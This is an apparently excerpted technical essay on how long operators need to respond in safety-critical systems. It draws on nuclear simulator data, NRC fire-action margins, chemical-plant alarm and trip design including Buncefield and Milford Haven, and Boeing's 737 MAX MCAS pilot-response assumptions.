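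The boiling-water results also show that the spread of response times differs between tasks even after dividing by the median. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the median ranged from 2.1 for loss of vacuum to 8.1 for loss of shutdown cooling, so σ ranged from about 0.45 to 1.27. Urgency may explain part of the difference, because the fuel was producing little heat when the shutdown cooling stopped and a crew could safely take its time. The ratio of 1.585 used in InSight-R is lower than the ratio for any of these ten faults.

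### How well exercises predict real events

Crews on a training course expect something to go wrong. Eight crews responded to the feedwater failure before its alarm sounded, about eight seconds into the fault, and Beare and colleagues doubted that as many would have done so in a working plant. The crews were also larger than the two or three people who normally run a reactor. The measured time is that of whoever acts first, so extra people make a fast response more likely. If each of four operators has an even chance of being faster than average, the chance that at least one is faster is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%.

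Researchers checked the simulator against plant records of similar events. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) found that experienced operators were generally faster in the simulator and that their times varied less. In real plants, operators took much longer to respond to events that developed slowly than to sudden ones, and their times varied more. The simulator did not reproduce this difference. Crews in a working plant have to notice a slow fault while busy with other things, whereas crews in an exercise are already looking for it.

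Krois and Haas estimated that response times in the simulator and in real events differed by a factor of six to seven for experienced boiling-water operators. Relatively inexperienced pressurised-water operators, however, seemed to take as long in the simulator as operators did in real events, or longer. When the researchers used records from the plant that the simulator copied, the two sets of times were closer. They called the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

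Operators usually recorded times to the nearest minute, often some time after the event, so a ten-second response can appear in the log as a full minute or as no time at all. The factor of six or seven is therefore too uncertain to use as a correction, but it is a good reason not to treat a simulator time as a cautious estimate.

Most newer data also come from exercises. The NRC's SACADA database collects results from simulator training, and a South Korean programme called HuREX includes crews in digital control rooms, where operators work mainly from computer screens. Both mainly record how often crews perform a task correctly, so they are more useful for estimating the chance of an error than the chance of a late response.

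### A relief valve that stays open

The Oak Ridge programme ended with a computer model of a crew. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) divided the crew's work into detecting the disturbance, processing information, operating equipment and recovering from errors. The model draws a time for each step from a distribution, and sometimes makes the simulated crew skip a step or perform it wrongly. Many runs produce a distribution of completion times.

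One test used a relief valve that sticks open and lets steam escape from the reactor. The crew had 33 minutes after the alarm to carry out 26 operations before the plant exceeded a safety limit. The test included a ten-minute wait before the procedure could begin and five minutes of equipment delays. In 1,000 runs, the average completion time was 24.6 minutes, and 99.9% of the runs finished before the limit.

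Kozinsky and colleagues then compared the model with 11 real failures of this kind, in which the operators took 1 to 50 minutes to shut down the reactor. The researchers added five minutes to each time to match the test scenario, giving a range of 6 to 55 minutes. They described the medians of the real and simulated times as approximately equal, but in the published figures the medians are 15 minutes for the real events and just over 24 for the model. The two sets of times may also have different end points, since the real times stop at the shutdown and the model's run until the crew has completed all its actions.

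The difference in spread matters more. When time required and time available are both lognormal, the lateness calculation in IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's current method, reduces to

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(*m*ₐ/*m*ᵣ)/√(σᵣ² + σₐ²))

where *m*ᵣ and σᵣ are the median and log standard deviation of time required, and *m*ₐ and σₐ are those of time available. The table applies this formula to the relief valve. In one column the limit is exactly 33 minutes. In the other, 33 minutes is the median and σₐ is 0.1, so the true limit could easily be three minutes earlier or later.

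| Source of crew times | Median (minutes) | σᵣ | Late, exact limit | Late, uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model | 24.5 | 0.09 | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Eleven real failures | 15 | 0.73 | 14% | 14% |

The typical real crew was more than nine minutes faster than the typical simulated crew, but real crews were far more likely to be late. Uncertainty about the time limit multiplies the simulated crews' risk of being late by nearly thirty because their completion times are tightly grouped, but hardly changes the risk for real crews, whose times already vary widely.

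The 14% is a rough figure because it comes from only eleven events, which happened in different circumstances, and some of the slower crews may have had good reason to wait. Kozinsky and colleagues expected real events to vary more than a model of one scenario, but a designer who relied on the 99.9% would be assuming that the next real event will resemble the modeled scenario. Kozinsky and colleagues concluded that response time alone is an inadequate basis for deciding which actions to leave to operators.

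### Doubling the time after a fire

In March 2005, the NRC proposed a margin for cases where it had almost no data. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC then required older plants to keep such cables apart. Plants could use a wall that resists fire for three hours. They could instead use either a one-hour wall or 20 feet of clear space if they also installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system.

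In the early 1990s, a widely used fire barrier material was found to resist fire for less time than it should. Rather than replace it, some plants planned, often without the NRC's approval, to send operators out to work valves and switches by hand if a fire disabled the normal controls. NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005) would have accepted such manual actions as another way to comply if the area also had detectors and automatic fire suppression. The proposal would have let people do part of the job of a passive barrier, which needs no response time.

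Each plant would have had to draw up a timeline from the detection of a fire until the reactor reached stable shutdown. At least one randomly chosen crew would then have had to carry out the actions in time. If operators might have to pass through smoke, they could have worn breathing apparatus for the demonstration. The plant would also have had to repeat the demonstrations periodically.

A successful demonstration would show only that the action was feasible. The NRC also wanted it to be reliable, meaning that different crews could repeat it under different conditions. The agency asked for extra time for three reasons. A demonstration cannot reproduce some conditions of a fire, such as toxic gas or radiation. Fires and plant conditions vary, so the real deadline may be earlier than the calculated one. People and crews also differ, and they need time to recover from their mistakes.

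The NRC searched for data from which to calculate the margin and found nothing relevant, so it convened a panel of experts. The panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the time taken in the demonstration. An action that took 15 minutes would need at least 30 minutes available. The NRC's draft guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2004), described the factor of two as a consensus minimum and said that some situations might need more.

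Doubling the demonstrated time adds little margin to a short action. If a demonstration takes 4 minutes, the factor of two leaves only 4 extra minutes for delays such as a blocked corridor or a broken radio. The NRC therefore asked for comments on a minimum addition of perhaps 10 minutes, which would raise the time needed in this example from 8 minutes to 14. It also asked whether the factor should range from two to four, depending on the action.

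The protection from doubling a demonstrated time depends on how much crew times vary. If the demonstration matches the median, only 0.7% of crews would take more than twice as long under the narrow spread assumed in InSight-R. In Beare and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated events, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median, and with that spread 24% would take more than twice as long. The figure for a fire action may be lower, because those measurements include the time to notice and diagnose the fault, which probably varies more than the time to walk to a valve and turn it.

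The crew in the demonstration might also be unusually fast. If crew times have a log standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of crews take more than twice the median time, but a second crew has about a 16% chance of taking more than twice as long as a randomly chosen first crew. Testing several crews and doubling their median time would remove much of this extra risk. The NRC relied instead on a realistic demonstration and a cautious calculated deadline, which would both reduce the chance of a late response in practice.

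The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006 after comments persuaded it that the rule would not achieve one of its main aims, to spare plants from applying for individual exemptions. In 2007 it published guidance for its staff on judging whether such actions were feasible and reliable. Older plants that wanted to rely on them instead of the required separation still had to apply for an exemption.

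## Chemical plants: when an alarm is enough and when shutdown must be automatic

Many faults in a chemical plant develop slowly enough for a person to handle. If the level in a tank rises too high, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator closes a valve. For faster or more dangerous faults, designers install an automatic trip, which stops the process when a measurement crosses a set limit. Nuclear regulators rely largely on the thirty-minute rule to choose between an alarm and a trip, but chemical engineers work out the available time for each hazard separately and also consider how often it is acceptable for the operator to fail.

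### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time from a failure in the process or its controls until the hazardous event, if no safety system acts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of companies that use engineering equipment, takes this definition from the international standard IEC 61508. The clock starts at the failure itself, which may be well before anyone can see a sign of it. The operator therefore gets only part of the process safety time:

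time available = process safety time − delay before the alarm − time the plant takes to respond

In EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time*, "alarm response time" means the delay before the alarm sounds, though readers could easily think it means the time an operator takes to respond.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives worked examples for storage tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Regulators, industry and trade unions wrote it after an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. In one example, the tank is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres. Fuel arrives at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by up to 4 centimetres a minute.

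Suppose filling should stop at 19.52 metres but continues. This level leaves the same spacing that HSE uses for a similar tank. The tank will overflow in 12 minutes, which is the process safety time. The first alarm sounds after five minutes, at 19.72 metres. Five minutes later, at 19.92 metres, a separate sensor triggers the trip, which has two minutes to stop the flow.

The operator should stop the flow before the trip has to, so the time available is at most five minutes. If the valve takes a minute to close, the operator has four minutes to respond. If the gauge also reads 4 centimetres too low, the alarm sounds a minute late and the operator has only three minutes to respond.

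The two minutes for the trip include time for someone to close another valve from the control room if the trip fails. Closing the valve is simple, but two minutes leaves very little time to notice the failure. If the operator took five minutes, as HSE allows after the first alarm, 60 cubic metres of fuel would overflow.

Another of HSE's examples is a tank with no trip, where the level rises about as fast as in the first example. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and adopted a cautious response time of ten minutes for all its tanks.

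| Level | Tank with a trip: height (m) | Minutes to overfill | Tank without a trip: height (m) | Minutes to overfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal maximum | 19.52 | 12 | 19.2 | 30 |
| First alarm | 19.72 | 7 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Second alarm, and trip if fitted | 19.92 | 2 | 20.0 | 10 |
| Overfill | 20.00 | 0 | 20.4 | 0 |

Allowing for the longer times means leaving more storage space empty. The company leaves about 540 cubic metres empty above the normal maximum in the tank without a trip, compared with 240 in the tank with one.

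### The credit for answering an alarm

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. Each safeguard that could prevent the accident on its own counts as a layer. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initial fault by each layer's probability of failing when needed. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on alarms by the consultancy exida, explains this calculation.

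Suppose a worker opens a valve once a week and picks the wrong one 1 time in 100, sending petrol into a tank that is already full. This happens 0.52 times a year. If the control-room operator fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10 and the trip fails 1 time in 50, the expected frequency of overflow is

0.52 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001 per year

or about once in 960 years. Without credit for the operator it is once in 96 years. To get back to the original figure, the owner would need a trip that fails only 1 time in 500.

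An operator who fails 1 time in 10 reduces the risk by a factor of ten. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims a larger reduction must treat the alarm and the operator as part of a safety instrumented system, which has to meet the standard BS EN 61511. Another HSE guide, on control systems, gives 1 failure in 10 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 as the best allowable figure where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

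*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100.

Whatever the factor, an alarm can be credited with it only if the operator can finish responding in time. HSE tells analysts to use a worst-case estimate of the time needed, one that covers both inexperienced staff and experienced staff who have never seen that alarm. The alarm must also be independent of the original fault. If overfilling begins because a gauge has stuck, an alarm driven by that gauge will not warn the operator.

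### How much time is enough

HSE sets no general minimum for the time an operator must have to respond, and expects each site to work out its own. The lateness calculation used for nuclear crews can give a rough estimate. A risk reduction factor of ten allows the whole layer, including the sensor, the operator and the valve, to fail 10% of the time. In an invented example, the equipment fails 2% of the time and the operator does the wrong thing 3% of the time, so about 5% of responses can be late. If the median response takes three minutes, and times vary as much as they did when nuclear crews dealt with a condenser leak, the operator must have nearly 13 minutes available.

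To reduce risk by a factor of 100, the whole layer can fail no more than 1% of the time. Even if equipment faults and wrong actions together caused failures only 0.5% of the time, the operator would need about 30 minutes to keep late responses to the remaining 0.5%. Reducing wrong actions that far would probably be harder than finding the extra time.

Minimum times in industry are similar. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, companies typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes when the operator can act from the control room. Sending someone out to a valve can take considerably longer.

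The American Petroleum Institute's tank standard, API 2350, sets default minimum response times of 60, 45, 30 and 15 minutes for its four categories of tank, according to the energy news site Inspenet. Owners use these defaults when they have not calculated a time for the particular tank. The trade magazine PROCESS Worldwide explains that the response time covers detecting the level, raising the alarm and stopping the flow. In HSE's first tank, a response time of 60 minutes would put the alarm 2.4 metres below the top, and 15 minutes would put it 60 centimetres below.

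An alarm that gives a long warning does not automatically count as a layer of protection. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, gives an example in which spherical tanks feed liquid to a vaporiser and an operator must switch tanks before one runs low. The ordinary level alarm does not count because it is part of the cause. A separate alarm gives more than 60 minutes' warning, but the analysis lists it only as a possible layer, "if action of the operator is quick enough", and recommends a written troubleshooting guide.

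*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) recommends directly measuring how quickly operators respond, a step that stops many companies from claiming credit for that response. HSE warns that walking through the task gives only a minimum time, to which the analyst must add time for hesitation, uncertainty and poor communication.

Exercises can support a factor of ten much more easily than a factor of 100. If operators failed 10% of the time, they would still pass ten independent exercises in a row about 35% of the time. It takes 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%, which is more realistic exercises than most sites could run for one alarm.

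An exercise also starts with the operator already in the control room. The staffing assessment published by HSE (2001) covers how long the operator may be away from the control room and whether a fault could become unrecoverable in that time.

### When a trip is required

A designer needs a trip if the operator cannot finish responding in time, or if the hazard requires greater reliability than a person can provide. BS EN 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. HSE's fuel-storage report accepts that no function that includes an operator's response can be rated SIL 2 or higher. HSE's older control-systems guide still allows a safety-related alarm to be SIL 2.

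HSE wants overfill protection of at least SIL 1, preferably automatic and separate from the tank's gauge, for petrol tanks with walls over 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. At just over that rate, the petrol in the first example's tank would take almost two and a half hours to rise from its normal maximum to the top. An operator would have plenty of time to respond, but HSE still prefers automatic protection. A company that wants to rely on an operator must show that the result is equally safe, and keep monitoring and auditing the operator's performance.

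HSE notes that operators may hesitate to shut down a process if they expect to be criticised for it, which is another reason to make shutdown automatic. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* takes the firmer position that an operator's response should never be the last defence.

Engineers still disagree about whether a safety instrumented function can include a human operator. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis, argues on its *Functional Safety Podcast* that an alarm prompting someone to press a button does not qualify, because the response is not automatic. But according to HSE's guidance, BS EN 61511 allows an operator to be part of the function.

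A trip must also meet a deadline. A common rule of thumb is that it should finish within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022) says in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that this appears to be a judgement about how cautious to be. In HSE's first tank, half the process safety time is six minutes, but when the trip starts, only two minutes remain before the tank overflows. A trip that took five minutes would satisfy the rule but finish too late to prevent the overflow.

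The trade magazine PTQ (2025) avoids this mistake by dividing process safety time into the time before the trip starts and the time left for it to work. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (January 2025), engineers misuse process safety time so often that the committee revising IEC 61511, the international version of the British standard, has defined a separate "maximum equipment response time."

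Trips can also fail. At Buncefield the gauge had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded. An independent high-level switch should have cut off the flow, but it did not work. HSE requires regular testing of trips because they may sit unused for years. It also accepts other protection where a trip would create a more serious danger elsewhere. For example, closing a valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge back along a pipeline.

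### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Several alarms may all depend on one operator, who may be busy with something else. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), points out that layer-of-protection analysis does not account for these other demands on the operator's time.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. About five hours after the disruption began, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes, including control screens that gave no proper overview, too many alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

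The two operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds, according to HSE's official investigation. If each operator had needed ten seconds just to read an alarm, they would have read about 128 between them and left 147 unread. The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The rate per operator at Milford Haven was nearly 13 times that threshold.

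The operators had hours to shut the unit down, but the screens and alarms made it very difficult to find out what was wrong.

A flood also weakens the case for giving credit for more than one alarm, because an operator who misses one alarm during a flood is likely to miss the others too. In an invented example, an operator misses an alarm 5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 90% of the time in a flood, and one fault in ten comes with a flood. The operator then misses 13.5% of alarms overall. If misses of two alarms were independent, the operator would miss both 1.8% of the time, but the true figure is 8.3%.

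HSE's control-systems guide recommends ranking alarms by urgency and suppressing redundant ones, such as a high-level alarm once the high-high alarm has sounded. Many companies use EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, now in its fourth edition (2024). Following its recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). At Milford Haven, a tenfold cut would still have left each operator with about 13 alarms in ten minutes, which counts as an alarm flood.

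## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumed pilot response of four seconds

In reactors and chemical plants, designers automate an action because a person may be too slow to take it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could act when nothing was wrong, and the pilots then had to stop it in time. Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

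### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Their housings tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the same surface to hold a steady path without constant pressure on the control column.

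*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse it with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the trim motor, and they then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

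The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On both flights that crashed, the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, which was a false intervention. The time available to the pilots depended on how far the stabiliser had already moved.

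### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner, the manufacturer rates possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A more severe rating brings stricter requirements. Boeing rated unintended MCAS action in normal flight as major, meaning it could reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload.

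Boeing reasoned that the pilots would notice the nose dropping, the column getting heavier or the trim wheel turning beside them. They could hold the aircraft level with the column or trim the nose back up. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure that included the cutout switches.

How much they had to overcome depended on how quickly they responded. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, gives the calculation. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

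0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome without difficulty. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*, Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions only at a slower rate of 0.20 degrees a second, which gives 0.8 degrees.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained Boeing's internal records and then wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which describes how the rating also affected the design. FAA guidance does not allow the failure of a single part to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing did not have to connect MCAS to a second sensor because an MCAS failure was rated as major. The assumption about pilots thus helped justify relying on one sensor.

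For extreme manoeuvres outside the normal range of flight, Boeing rated the same failure as hazardous, so it could happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that an aircraft would be in that range. The fault itself could therefore occur as often as once in 10,000 hours:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from guidance for choosing flight tests and does not belong in this kind of calculation.

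### From a test pilot's delay to a design assumption

The four seconds come from FAA guidance for test flights. When test pilots set off a fault on purpose, they must wait before correcting it, to allow for the slower response of an ordinary crew. The usual delay is one second of recognition time, for noticing that something is wrong, and three seconds of reaction time.

Such a test shows whether the aircraft can survive if the pilot starts to respond after four seconds, but not whether pilots will start that soon. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers nevertheless seemed to use the delay as a prediction of how quickly pilots would respond correctly. The four seconds also exclude the time the pilot needs to complete the correction.

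Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume one second without evidence, even for a confusing fault. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. It traced the three seconds to autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become more reliable, and pilots may watch them less closely.

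The studies the panel did find suggested longer times. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and react to abnormal events than the guidance allows, even when they expected the events. In FAA studies, general-aviation pilots, including private pilots, took many seconds to respond, and sometimes many minutes. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to correct it, so a response time that is realistic for a test flight may be far too short for an airline crew on an ordinary flight.

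### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had early evidence that pilots could respond slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, its pilots dealt with a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and judged the result catastrophic.

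A Boeing engineer then asked colleagues whether trained pilots would respond quickly enough to justify rating the failure hazardous, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate it catastrophic. One of the pilots, who had reacted more quickly, replied that the question needed more analysis, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

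Boeing recorded the results in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The documents gave four seconds as a typical reaction time and kept the hazardous rating for such manoeuvres. They also stated that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, because the pilots could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

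The test showed that a trained pilot could take ten seconds to respond, and Boeing knew what would happen if one did. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would take that long, and the test involved a more extreme manoeuvre than the flights that later crashed.

### The alerts that the tests left out

To test the effects of an MCAS failure, Boeing moved the simulator's stabiliser directly instead of feeding the aircraft a false sensor reading. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The NTSB points out that in a real sensor failure, the same false reading also sets off other alerts.

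On all three flights with the fault, including the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on around take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS started only after the crew had retracted the flaps, so the pilots were already dealing with what looked like a different emergency. Pilots usually respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but MCAS had made it necessary to raise it.

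Each alert can lead to a different checklist. The earlier Lion Air crew, who landed safely, went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser. The crew of flight 610 also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing, with the FAA's approval, had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Research cited by the NTSB suggests that several competing alerts can require more attention than pilots have. Pilots may then focus too narrowly and respond late or in the wrong order. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 received a series of failure messages after the plane's airspeed probes became blocked, and the plane crashed in the Atlantic. French investigators concluded that the messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. As in the alarm flood at Milford Haven, extra warnings made the fault harder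 to identify.

Surprise lengthens a pilot's response time, as it does a driver's. A sudden alert can also trigger a startle reflex, which briefly interrupts thought and movement. A test pilot who has read the day's plan is unlikely to be surprised or startled, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to set response times from studies that included surprise and realistic conditions.

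### A quick reaction and the right action

The flight recorders show what the three crews did after MCAS started.

| Flight | First automatic movement | Use of the trim switches | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | 10 seconds | Countered several movements | Used after several movements | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Not used | Crashed |
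| Ethiopian 302 | 9 seconds | Partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second | Used after the second movement, then apparently reversed | Crashed |

On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to trim the nose back up about three seconds after the first movement ended, and about 12 seconds after it started. The response was within Boeing's four-second assumption if measured from the end of the movement, but took three times as long as assumed if measured from the start. In nine seconds at 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would have moved about 2.4 degrees, more than twice the distance in Boeing's calculation. The captain may have pulled on the column earlier, but that would not have stopped the stabiliser.

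MCAS started again about five seconds after the captain stopped trimming. The captain countered this second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and one pilot flipped them shortly afterwards. That was at least 17 seconds after MCAS first acted, not counting the captain's trimming or the second movement.

The cutout switches kept the stabiliser from moving any further but did not reverse the movement it had already made. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, but the force of the air on the tail made it hard to move. The crew apparently reconnected the motor, and about 32 seconds before impact they trimmed the nose up twice, very briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew had found the right switches but had not used the motor to trim the aircraft fully before switching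 it off.

MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of Lion Air 610, or about once every 18 seconds, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. They never used the cutout switches, which would have stopped MCAS. Their first response kept the aircraft flying for several minutes, but they needed more time than they had to reach the right one.

The pilots' quick reactions may have made the fault harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they used the trim switches, so the problem seemed to have gone away for the next five seconds.

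Before the accidents, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Pilots then repeated the hazard tests in a simulator and kept the existing ratings. In June a test pilot reported that MCAS was undoing the pilot's trim during a slow manoeuvre. One engineer replied that this was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation.

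A simple calculation shows why repetition matters. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two MCAS movements that nobody corrected. Suppose that each movement is 2.5 degrees, so the limit is 5 degrees. If *c* is the amount that the pilots trim back each time, they reach the limit after

*n* = 5 / (2.5 − *c*)

movements. A crew that trims back 2 degrees each time reaches it after ten movements, or about three minutes at Lion Air 610's pace. With 2.4 degrees it takes 50 movements and about 15 minutes, and a crew that corrects every movement completely never reaches it. This leaves out the effect of airspeed, which also changes the force on the column. But it shows that the pilots had no single deadline: how completely they corrected each movement determined how much time they had left.

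### The estimate that 99 crews in 100 would respond in time

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. Under the change, pilots had to use the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false sensor reading caused repeated nose-down trim, and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk of letting the aircraft keep flying.

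The FAA assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reported this as a conclusion that 99 crews in 100 could respond successfully within ten seconds. Even on that assumption, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

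The predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail. Suppose that response times are lognormal, with a median of four seconds, the time that Boeing called typical. If the log standard deviation is 0.5, about 3.3% of crews take longer than ten seconds, and the FAA's prediction rises from 15 crashes to about 50. If times vary as much as they did when nuclear crews investigated a condenser leak, the share is 15%, and the prediction rises to more than 200. To keep late responses to 1% with that much variation, the median response time would have to be about 1.3 seconds.

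The estimate also depends on what counts as a successful response. The Lion Air crew could have reacted within ten seconds every time and still have crashed, because they never disconnected the motor. If only the first reaction counted, they would have been included among the 99.

The next crew known to have faced the fault was on Ethiopian 302, and the captain first used the trim switches after about 12 seconds. If the FAA's estimate had been right, only one failure in 100 would have met a crew that slow. One flight cannot establish the true rate, but Boeing's 2012 session had already produced one slow response from two pilots, and the FAA did not know about it.

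An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. According to the House committee, the office's draft report implied that the assumptions about reaction time were wrong. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

### How the redesign made a slow response survivable

In a meeting with American Airlines pilots after the first crash, a Boeing official denied that a single fault could make MCAS fail, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system. Boeing was relying on the pilots as the backup. The new software, which the FAA approved in November 2020 after a 20-month grounding, relies on them much less.

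MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. The disagreements on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights were far larger, so the new software would not have moved the stabiliser on either flight.

If both sensors wrongly show a similar high angle, MCAS can still act, but only once for each high-angle event. It also cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. They still have to notice the movement and correct it. A pilot who takes 12 seconds instead of four faces a heavier column for a while, but can still control the pitch with it.

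Boeing made a similar change for faults in the flight control computers. Each computer now checks the other's commands to the stabiliser and stops erroneous ones, so surviving such a fault no longer depends on how fast the pilots react. The FAA appointed an independent board of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the new MCAS, and published the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

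Boeing limited what the software can do, and pilot training changed as well. Limiting the software is more dependable than keeping the old design and training pilots to respond faster, because it also protects the crews who are slowest to respond.

### The law on realistic response times

In its April 2020 *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee*, the FAA promised to have the assumptions in safety assessments validated and to review how crews recognise single and multiple failures. Congress went further that December with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the Act as a response to the two crashes and the inquiries that followed.

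The act added a rule on pilot response time to federal law as section 44743 of title 49, *Pilot training requirements*. It bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has accounted for "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts. The rule covers passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions.

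Manufacturers broadly agree with the principle. Section 4.2 of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) would let designers keep using standard recognition and reaction times if they validate them for the particular failure. Representative pilots would face the failure in realistic conditions, including surprise, and designers would change the aircraft or its safety assessment if the pilots took too long. The association wants industry to develop the method, which the FAA could then cite in its guidance.

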